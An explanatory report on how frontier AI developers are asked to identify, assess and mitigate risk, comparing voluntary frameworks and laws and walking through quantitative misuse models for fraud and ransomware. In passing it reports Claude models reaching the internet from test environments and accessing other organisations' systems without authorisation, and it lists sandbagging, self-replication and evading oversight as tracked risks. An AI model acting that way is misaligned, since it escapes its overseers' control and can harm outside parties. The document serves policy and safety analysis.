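# How Frontier AI Developers Are Asked to Identify, Assess and Mitigate Risk Across a Model's Lifecycle

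## Voluntary frameworks and what they ask of developers

In frontier AI risk management, developers of the most capable AI models identify the harm a model could do, estimate how likely and how large that harm is, and work to reduce it. Since 2023, governments, the G7, a US standards agency and the developers themselves have published texts on what this process should include. The process starts before a model exists and continues for as long as people use it. Most of the texts are voluntary, but legislators in the European Union and some US states have since turned parts of the process into legal duties.

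### Frontier models, their lifecycle and two kinds of harm

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so the boundary moves as models improve. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier AI in the same relative way, as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Legislators need a threshold they can check, so they count the arithmetic operations used in training. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶.

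A model passes through roughly six stages. In planning, the developer decides what to build, what data to use and how much computing power to use. In training, computers adjust the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its behaviour. Training produces usable intermediate versions, called checkpoints, well before it ends. Testing follows, though developers can also test checkpoints during training. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often before outsiders have access. Release can be gradual. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, and Fortune (2026) reported that it added another 150 organisations in June 2026.

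The last stage is use and updates, when the developer may retrain the model, connect it to new tools or withdraw it. Withdrawal works only while the developer controls the weights. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that a developer can do very little to recall a model once the public can download its weights.

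People can deliberately misuse a model, for instance to automate a cyberattack or to get help with a biological weapon. A model can also cause harm through its own behaviour, against its operator's intent. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. The two problems need different remedies, such as closing malicious customers' accounts to stop misuse after release and sealing test environments to contain the model itself.

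### From the 2023 pledges to the 2026 accord

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced the first of these frameworks, a set of voluntary commitments from seven US companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to make sure their products were safe before releasing them, including through testing by their own staff and by outsiders. They also promised cybersecurity safeguards, technical means of identifying AI-generated content, and research on risks to society, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press at the time that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

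Eight more companies joined that September. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

On 30 October 2023 the G7 governments issued an international counterpart, the Hiroshima Process (2023) code of conduct. It has eleven actions and no list of signatories. The governments call on any organisation that develops advanced AI, whether a company, a university or a public body, to follow it. Two of the actions contain most of the guidance on risk management.

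Under Action 1 of the G7 text, developers are asked to "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle", with measures throughout development as well as before and during deployment. They should combine internal testing with independent external testing, do it in secure environments and at several checkpoints, and keep records of datasets, processes and decisions so that others can trace what happened. The testing should cover both accidental and intentional risks. Developers should attend to seven groups of risk, including weapons, offensive hacking, bias, threats to democratic values, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

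Action 2 applies after release. It asks developers to look for vulnerabilities and, where appropriate, for incidents and patterns of misuse, and to fix what they find. The G7 suggests prizes and bounties for outsiders who report weaknesses, and asks developers to keep records of reported incidents.

Under the Hiroshima code, organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but the code gives no guidance on when a risk becomes substantial. The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 went further on this point. Sixteen organisations signed at first. Nine were from the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI), two from South Korea (Samsung Electronics and Naver), two from the United Arab Emirates (the Technology Innovation Institute and G42), and one each from Canada (Cohere),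 France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu.ai). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that others had joined by February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks in time for the next summit, in France.

Outcome 1 of the commitments has five parts. The signatories undertook to:

1. assess risks across the lifecycle, always before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
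2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close a model comes to them;
3. explain how they will find and apply mitigations that keep risks within those thresholds, including security for unreleased weights;
4. set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue only if the remaining risk would stay below it;
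5. keep investing in their ability to do all this.

The fourth part contains the furthest-reaching promise in any of the voluntary texts. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But they set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments only as appropriate.

NIST's contribution is the most detailed of the group and the least settled. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published a first draft of its misuse guide, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Nobody signs it; it is guidance, addressed mainly to the company that first develops a model, with shorter advice for cloud providers, hosting platforms, app makers and others further along the supply chain. It covers misuse only, and the institute expressly leaves out accidental harm. It concentrates on marginal risk,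 meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Its core is a list of seven objectives:

1. **Identify potential misuse risk.** Before developing the model, anticipate who might misuse it and how (the draft's "threat profiles").
2. **Plan to manage misuse risk.** Match safeguards to expected capabilities, and fit the development schedule to the time and resources those safeguards need.
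3. **Protect the model from unauthorized access**, where theft would create or add to the risk.
4. **Measure misuse risk.** Test capabilities during training, after training and once the model is part of a product.
5. **Mitigate misuse risk before deployments**, and change or delay a deployment if the risk remains too high.
6. **Monitor and respond to misuse** after deployment.
7. **Disclose misuse risk management practices** to the public and to others who need the information.

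For each objective, the institute lists practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and examples of documentation that would show a developer had done so. Planning, protection and disclosure may apply at every stage. IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* asked NIST to reorder the first draft's objectives to follow a model's life from pre-training assessment to post-incident analysis. The second draft kept seven objectives but included more on timing. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the material on timing and requested five further changes. The first concerned risk thresholds, which the Seoul signatories had promised to set almost ten months earlier.

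NIST appears never to have finished the document. The comment period set in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* ended on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, still lists the document as in consultation. Werner (2024), in an update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* marked March 2026, treats the second draft as current. Neither source is official, but no final text has surfaced.

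In July 2025 the European Commission published the general-purpose AI code of practice, whose safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the chapter agree to write a safety and security framework, identify and analyse systemic risks, decide whether those risks are acceptable, apply safety and security mitigations, report on each model, assign responsibility internally, and report serious incidents. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the code's signatories. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign any of the code. The chapter singles out weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so it covers a model's own behaviour as well as misuse.

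The United States reversed its policy on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary pre-release review for "covered frontier models", according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Fortune reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each called the order an important step.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to verify them, an outside auditor and a board committee. They also agreed to monitor capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and to ensure models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways". The first deadlines emerged at a meeting on 3 December.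 According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The White House's list of attendees named SpaceX in place of xAI, which had been on the September list.

### The texts set against the lifecycle

The table lists each text's main requests by stage. A dash means the text contains no request specific to that stage, though a general phrase such as "across the lifecycle" may still cover it.

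| Text | Planning | Training | Testing | Internal deployment | Release | Use and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | – | – | Internal and external testing | Cybersecurity safeguards | Make sure the product is safe first | Ways to identify AI-generated content |
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Apply the actions to design, where applicable | Test at several checkpoints; keep traceable records | Internal and independent external tests | Limit access to weights | Transparency report for significant new releases | Monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse |
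| Seoul commitments (2024) | Set thresholds; assess risk "as appropriate" | Assess risk "as appropriate"; watch the distance to thresholds | Assess risk, considering outside evaluations | Secure unreleased weights | Proceed only if remaining risk is below thresholds | Keep checking that mitigations are adequate |
| NIST AI 800-1 draft (2025) | Objectives 1 and 2 | Objectives 3 and 4 | Objective 4, including attacks on the safeguards | Objective 3; consider restricting and logging staff access | Objective 5 | Objectives 6 and 7 |
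| EU code, safety and security chapter (2025) | Write a framework; identify systemic risks | Lighter evaluations at set trigger points | Full risk analysis and decision on acceptability | Secure unreleased weights | Model report | Report serious incidents; update the model report |
| White House Accord (2026) | – | Monitor capabilities and alignment | – | – | – | Monitor capabilities and alignment |

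The texts are most alike on testing before release. They contain the fewest requests about internal deployment, and most of those concern protecting the weights from theft, with few covering what a model might do while the developer's own staff are using it. The accord's wording on unintended access comes closest to addressing this, and it followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of models that had reached beyond their test environments.

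### What "obligation" means here

In this field, a commitment is a promise that a developer makes voluntarily. Breaking it may damage the company's reputation or its goodwill in government, but carries no fine. The Verge noted that because the 2023 pledges were voluntary, there was no punishment for failing to follow through. Trump told reporters that the 2026 accord was morally binding, and Infosecurity Magazine noted that it created no new regulatory requirements. The accord also named no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so two companies could keep the same promise in quite different ways. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats the accord as a light regulatory approach, which the president described as "self-policing".

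The frameworks differ in how strongly they word their expectations. The Seoul signatories state what they "will" do. Most of the Hiroshima code uses "should" and "are encouraged to", with an occasional "commit". Many of NIST's recommendations begin with "consider", and a developer may replace any practice with another, ideally with a written explanation of why the substitute works at least as well. Even the Seoul signatories may change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and they may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or would expose sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

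Voluntary guidance can also lose its policy basis when a government changes. The institute's January 2025 draft was based partly on the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. NIST released the draft on 15 January, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January.

Developers are obliged to assess risk before training only where a law or contract requires it. Elsewhere, they may have voluntarily committed to do so, or a government may have recommended it.

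### How a promise becomes a legal duty

The EU and California have linked voluntary frameworks to law in different ways. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Signing the code of practice is optional, but providers may rely on the code to show that they meet these duties. Providers that don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance another way.

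California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) builds on the companies' own policies. It requires a large frontier developer to write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and comply with it. A developer that doesn't follow its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a sentence that was once a statement of intent can now be the basis of a penalty. The law still leaves much of the content to the developer, which may change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. Since developers largely choose the commitments they can be penalized for breaking, they have some reason to promise carefully.

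New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are part of the same line of state legislation. New York's law, like California's, relies on safety protocols that large developers write and publish themselves. The accord's signatories also left open the possibility of federal rules, saying that as technology evolves, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

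Turning a list of promises into law is difficult. OpenAI has proposed a blueprint for a federal framework, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines what it would take to make that blueprint work. It argues that the obligations OpenAI lists have to be met in sequence, and that the most important ones (severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a check before government purchases) depend on prerequisites the blueprint doesn't state. The same objection would apply to any law that copied the accord, because audits require a standard and the accord's signatories have only agreed to meet and write one.

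OpenAI is also the clearest example of a company fitting its own policy to existing law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, serves both as the framework that SB 53 requires in California and as the public summary of the safety and security framework that the code calls for in the EU. It uses "systemic" for both California's "catastrophic" risk and the EU's "systemic" risk, and defines the term to include a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. This closely follows California's definition, although the statute also counts serious injuries. OpenAI's reports on individual models likewise serve as "model reports" in the EU and "transparency reports" in California.

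Some parts of OpenAI's framework apply only in the US or only in the EU. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with SB 53, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the EU code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. If OpenAI finds that it has not followed the EU code, it will draw up a remediation plan. For models under the EU AI Act, it will update a model report when it has reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds, and for its most capable models it will consider every six months whether an update is due. OpenAI will review the whole framework at least once a year and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

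OpenAI's older policy, the Preparedness Framework, stays in place alongside the new governance framework. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older document the foundation of its approach, including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". It may define catastrophic risk differently, and it does not depend on the laws' compute thresholds. A regulator can most easily hold OpenAI to the governance framework, while commitments found only in the Preparedness Framework are probably closer to ordinary voluntary ones. The mapping is OpenAI's own reading of what the law requires, and a regulator or court could reject it.

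Legal status has not made all of the language firmer. At Seoul, OpenAI and the other signatories said they would assess risks across the lifecycle. Under OpenAI's governance framework, risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", and the company "may" seek input from outside experts. The framework does commit the company to evaluating models before deployment and to not deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The process covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal deployments only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around the mechanisms meant to oversee it.

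## Identifying risks and modelling misuse before training

Before training, a developer has no model to test, so it assesses risk using lists of known dangers, evidence about earlier models, and estimates of what criminals or hostile states would do with a better model. These judgements determine which tests the developer prepares and how much time and money it sets aside for safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives the most detailed public instructions for this stage under the first objective of its NIST draft.

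### Drawing up the list

Part of the list may come from a regulator. The EU code, for example, names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm (CBRN), cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A prescribed list makes companies easier to compare and prevents them from dropping a risk just because it is hard to measure. Such a list also becomes outdated, so the code asks signatories to look for other systemic risks their own models might create.

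There is no fixed method for listing possible misuses before training. OpenAI draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent specialists, government agencies and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests letting experts experiment freely with intermediate checkpoints, since they might find misuses that nobody had listed. This requires a partly trained model, so it can only correct a list made before training.

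An open search turns up more candidates than a company can study, so the company needs a filter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the filter OpenAI adopted in April 2025 counts a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A drawback is that a danger nobody knows how to measure is excluded, however large it may be. OpenAI puts some such dangers in a second tier, called Research Categories, for which it is still developing threat models and tests. These include self-replication, deliberate underperformance in tests ("sandbagging"), and nuclear and radiological capabilities.

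The developer also has to forecast what a planned model will be able to do in order to judge which of the listed risks it could raise. Under Practice 1.1 of the NIST draft, it bases this forecast on proxy models, which are deployed models with similar capabilities. For example, a company planning a successor to a model it released a year ago would collect evidence on how often people misused the older model, how useful it was for harmful or dual-use work, and how well its safeguards held. The company would then record how it expects the two models to differ and how uncertain it is. The institute tells developers to give the most weight to models that many people have used and studied, and to consider the resources behind the new model as well as its design.

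If a less capable model already presents a misuse risk, its successor probably will too, and the institute recommends giving that risk priority in testing. If the weaker model doesn't present the risk, the developer learns much less, because the new model may succeed where the old one failed. More data, computing power and parameters generally improve performance, but the institute warns that they predict particular dangerous capabilities only imprecisely. When a forecast is uncertain and its range includes a dangerous result, the developer should consider testing more often during training and planning stronger safeguards.

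No public record shows how accurate such forecasts have been. The best-documented recent surprise came from testing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments of Astra, then an upcoming model, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. To check the accuracy of forecasts, the institute recommends that developers keep their past risk predictions and compare them with what the proxy models did in the world.

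### Which risks companies track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also has a governance framework, dated May 2026, which covers the same four risks as the EU code. Its loss-of-control category includes a model that people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

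Manipulation has moved between these lists. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in the April 2025 revision, saying it would address the problem through its Model Spec (the document describing how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse. Thirteen months later, harmful manipulation appeared in the governance framework, most likely because the EU code requires it. OpenAI already estimates severity and probability for the other three risks (CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control), but it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, has set no risk tiers for it, and has only begun to work out how to assess it.

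The other large developers' lists partly overlap with OpenAI's. In their 2025 versions, Anthropic set thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, and kept cyberattacks under observation. Google DeepMind covered CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and was exploring how to handle a model that works against its overseers. Meta covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Companies can revise these lists whenever they choose, so the 2025 versions are better evidence of how much companies differ than of what each one tracks today. OpenAI's list may change again. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023.

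Critics have called the lists too narrow. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its list, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. According to Fortune (2025), several AI safety and security experts praised the revision's clearer categories and its attention to self-replication and evasion of safeguards, while others voiced concern. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas, but noted that other laboratories do some of the same things.

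NIST's first draft drew similar complaints about its scope. In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked the institute to address systems of interacting AI agents, where misuse can cascade from one agent to the next. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) pointed out that some AI models built for biology fall outside the legal definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which requires at least tens of billions of parameters. The guidance could therefore fail to cover a small specialised model that is dangerous.

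Developers and officials have answers to some of this. OpenAI argues that influence operations are best addressed by monitoring after release and are less suited to tests before deployment. That is a reasonable claim about when to act, but a company can still list a risk that it plans to manage mostly after release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute concedes in its second draft that people can misuse many smaller models, and refers developers to other guidance for those. There is also a practical case for a short list, since analyzing even one scenario properly takes a lot of scarce expert time, and a company that lists fifty risks may study none of them well.

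### Building a threat profile

The next step is to turn a category such as "cyber offence" into something an analyst can estimate. Under Practice 1.2, a developer writes a set of threat profiles before training. Each profile names the actor, the chain of tasks the actor must complete, the model's relevance to each task, and the resulting harm.

Payment fraud is a simple example. The actor is an organised group that impersonates a supplier and persuades a company to pay a false invoice, and the harm is the company's loss. The group has to choose a target, research its staff and suppliers, write a convincing message, keep up the correspondence, receive the money and move it where the company can't recover it. A language model could help a good deal with the research, writing and correspondence, but much less with finding a bank account that will accept the payment and stay open until the group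 has withdrawn the money.

The institute asks for this breakdown because a model usually helps with only some of the tasks. A profile that goes straight from writing excellent emails to stealing millions leaves out the steps where most attempts fail. One capability may also need several profiles. A criminal gang and a hostile state might both use a model to find software vulnerabilities automatically, but they would choose different targets and do different damage.

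In an appendix, the institute gives more detailed advice on chemical and biological misuse. It separates states, which often have expert teams and specialised facilities, from three kinds of non-state actor: an organised violent group with some funding, a single person with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Analysts rate each on laboratory experience, available time, access to materials, and skill in using AI models, including getting round their safeguards.

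They then ask which barriers a model could lower. Technical barriers include a lack of scientific knowledge and of the hands-on skill people normally learn in a laboratory. Operational barriers include the need for equipment and money, and suppliers that screen customers. A model can't provide a building or a machine, though it might suggest a substitute. The institute also lists motivational barriers, such as fear of being identified or a belief that the task is too hard. A model could weaken these by making a complicated process look manageable, even if its technical advice is mediocre. Because the barriers interact, an actor who overcomes the technical ones but not the operational ones may do little harm.

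Because this work is laborious, the institute reserves detailed profiles mainly for models that may extend what malicious actors can already do with chemical or biological agents. For other models, it considers comparison with a proxy model usually enough. Developers can prioritise the scenarios that need study by how severe the harm would be, how much difference the model would make to the actor, and how likely a model is to overcome the relevant barrier within the assessment period. For example, a professional laboratory that can already make a known pathogen would score low on the second criterion, however dangerous it is, because the model would add little to its abilities.

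Because these profiles are sensitive, the institute advises care in publishing detailed scenarios, risk estimates and any new route to harm that the analysis uncovers. It thinks developers can usefully publish their general method and broad categories of actor. Outsiders will therefore often be able to check that a developer followed a method, but not that its conclusions are sound.

### From a profile to yearly harm

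Practice 1.3 asks for the likelihood and impact of each profile, in numbers as well as words where possible. The analyst considers how many malicious actors exist, how willing and able they are, what tools they already have, and how well society can defend itself. For misuse that happens many times a year, four quantities capture most of this:

**Expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success**

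If an attacker must complete every step of an attack, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Five steps with a 90% chance each give an overall chance of 59%. A model that raises one of these from 90% to 99% increases the overall chance by only a tenth. If one step were a bottleneck with a 50% chance, raising that to 75% would increase the overall chance by half. Much of a threat profile's value comes from finding such bottlenecks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis by Rodriguez and others that defined a bottleneck as any step taking at least 10% of an attack's total resources, then estimated how much AI reduced the resources each bottleneck required.

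The fraud profile can be put into the formula with invented numbers. Suppose 200 groups with existing tools each make 12 attempts a year, succeed 2.5% of the time and take $50,000 per success:

200 × 12 × 2.5% × $50,000 = $3.0 million a year

With the new model, each group has time for 15 attempts and succeeds 3% of the time:

200 × 15 × 3% × $50,000 = $4.5 million a year

The marginal risk is the difference, $1.5 million a year. The number of attempts rises by only a quarter and the success rate by only a fifth, but total harm rises by half because the two factors multiply.

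Next, suppose safeguards deny the model's help to 80% of the groups. The 160 blocked groups carry on as before and cause $2.4 million of harm. The other 40 cause $0.9 million, for a total of $3.3 million. The residual marginal risk is therefore $0.3 million, a fifth of the original. Whether that is acceptable depends on the developer's risk tolerance, which the formula doesn't determine.

The calculation also assumes that the 40 groups are typical. If they were the busiest and made half of all attempts, the residual would be $0.75 million, even though the safeguards still stopped 80% of groups.

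The answer is sensitive to its inputs. Each row below changes one assumption in the example, before any safeguards:

| Change to the invented example | Harm with existing tools | Harm with the new model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0m | $4.5m | $1.5m |
| The new model leaves the success rate at 2.5% | $3.0m | $3.75m | $0.75m |
| The new model raises the success rate to 4% | $3.0m | $6.0m | $3.0m |
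| The success rate with existing tools is really 2% | $2.4m | $4.5m | $2.1m |
| Existing tools already allow 14 attempts at 2.8% | $3.9m | $4.5m | $0.6m |
| The new model attracts 50 more groups | $3.0m | $5.6m | $2.6m |

Raising the new success rate by one percentage point doubles the marginal risk, and changing the old rate by half a point changes it by 40%, even though the old rate describes past crime rather than the new model. A developer can measure uplift carefully in tests and still get the total wrong because it doesn't know how often fraud succeeds today.

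### SaferAI's model of cyber misuse

The non-profit SaferAI has built the most fully documented public version of this calculation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the four-factor formula to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading state agencies. The researchers chose attacks that were common in the past, realistic, distinct from one another, and likely to benefit from AI.

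For each scenario, they first estimated the harm in a world where attackers get no useful help from AI. Their worked example is ransomware against small businesses, in which criminals steal a company's data, encrypt its systems and demand payment. They assumed 10 groups, each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success, which gives $102 million in damage a year.

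The researchers estimated the chance of success using the stages in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. For instance, they gave attackers a 90% chance of collecting the data and an 80% chance of completing the final encryption stage. They estimated the damage at $815,000, assuming that 30% of victims pay an average ransom of $550,000 and adding $650,000 for recovery.

They also checked whether the result was plausible. At these rates, each ten-person group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransom, or $210,000 a person before costs. With an estimated 3,000 people in the business, that implies about $600 million in ransoms worldwide, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. The check rules out a total that is wrong by a factor of a hundred, but it covers only ransom income, which is a small part of the total harm, and it could miss errors in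 several inputs that offset each other.

Extrapolating from past crime to future AI is harder. The researchers tied each factor to one of two tests of hacking ability: Cybench, with 40 competition-style puzzles, or BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. They then asked experts to estimate, for example, how many groups would attempt such attacks, and how often they would succeed, if an AI model could solve a given task and all easier ones.

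The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each question, every expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then estimated again. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 such estimates from each person. The researchers then used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing many thousands of random combinations from the experts' ranges, to produce a range for total harm.

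The human experts covered only that one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different imaginary specialists. They compared the two methods on the ransomware case. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate.

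In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models available in October 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline. Harm from amateur phishing rose the most, which the simulated experts attributed to the models' ability to personalise emails and gather information about targets. Estimated harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and that they also tended to produce ranges that were too narrow and left out the high values in the baseline. Because the second explanation is a fault in the method, the two falls are weak evidence that AI hinders attackers. The factor that contributed most to the increases varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per actor.

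The estimates are very uncertain. For ransomware attacks on small businesses with the AI available in October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates of yearly harm range from $8.8 million at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th, about 200 times as much, with a most likely value near $103 million. With an AI model that can solve every task in the two tests, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. The human experts' estimates had even heavier tails. Some individual experts also gave odd answers. One gave a value a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

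The researchers rightly advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. A company that set a limit of $500 million a year for this scenario could not tell from these results whether it was over the limit. The estimates are more useful for comparing scenarios and locating disagreement. If two experts differ by a factor of ten on total harm, the risk model shows whether they disagree about the number of gangs, the chance of getting in, or the size of the ransom. Less than a year after the study, OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, so the estimates for an AI model that solves every task are probably more relevant now.

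### Rare catastrophes

Biological attacks that kill thousands are too rare to yield useful incident counts, unlike ransomware attacks, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute lists sparse historical data among the main obstacles to assessing chemical and biological risk.

Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that an absence of attacks carries some information because it puts an upper limit on how frequent they can be, but this limit is loose. If an event has not happened in 30 years and its yearly chance has stayed constant, the data can exclude, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 10%. They can't distinguish a chance of one in a hundred from one in a million. For an event that would cost $50 billion, those two chances mean expected harm of $500 million or $50,000 a year. The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, and a new AI model might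 change it.

Expert judgement can only partly fill the gap. In the cyber study, experts gave ranges for average harm, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to estimate extreme outcomes intuitively. They suggest modelling extremes separately, and note that a decision-maker may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount.

Other researchers have set more modest goals to match the available evidence. According to the methodology paper, Wisakanto and others sort harms into broad bands, each spanning orders of magnitude, and avoid precise probabilities. Righetti and Halstead ask conditional questions about biology, such as how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI let an extra 10% of science undergraduates synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. A developer can use such an estimate to decide which test results should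 worry it, without claiming to know how often attacks will happen.

So the objection to a single expected-harm figure is largely right for rare catastrophes. It doesn't apply to writing the threat profile, though, because the chain of tasks and the barriers are useful even without numbers.

### Small increases that add up

Marginal risk depends on what counts as an existing tool. The NIST draft tells developers to include existing AI models in the baseline, so each release raises the baseline for the next one. In the fraud example, suppose five successive models each increase harm by 10% over the tools available at the time. Harm rises from $3.0 million to $4.8 million, an increase of 61%, but a company that investigated only increases above $0.5 million would approve all five models because each adds less than that.

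Competition makes this worse. Once one company has released a model, every later developer of an equally capable model can truthfully say that its own adds almost no risk.

A fixed baseline avoids the problem. OpenAI uses one for biological and chemical threats, where its second risk tier concerns meaningful help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. SaferAI's baseline has a similar effect because it assumes attackers get no benefit from AI. But a fixed baseline overstates what any one decision can change. Withholding a sixth model would not undo the harm from the first five, particularly if the public can download their weights.

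The two baselines suit different decisions. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that release would add, while anyone judging whether AI misuse as a whole is becoming intolerable needs to know the total added since a fixed date. Practice 1.3 requires only the first, but reporting both would take little extra work because the second uses the same formula with older inputs.

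### Attackers and defenders who adapt

The fraud example holds most of its inputs fixed, but real criminals and their victims adapt. Banks that noticed more fraud might add checks that cut the success rate with the new model to 2%. Harm would then return to $3.0 million and the marginal risk would be zero, although the groups were making more attempts than before. Alternatively, the groups might use their better messages on larger companies. If the average loss rose to $80,000, harm would reach $7.2 million and the marginal risk $4.2 million, nearly three times the original estimate. The model's measured effect on attempts is the same in both cases.

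Cybercrime changes quickly even without AI. One survey cited in the SaferAI report found that the average ransom payment rose 2.6 times in a year, and a later edition found that it had halved. Cl0p, a criminal group known for both encrypting and stealing data, now often steals it without encrypting it. Because of such changes, Murray and colleagues expect to update, retire and replace their models. They left improved defences out of the calculation because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. If defenders turn out to be quick, the results will be too high.

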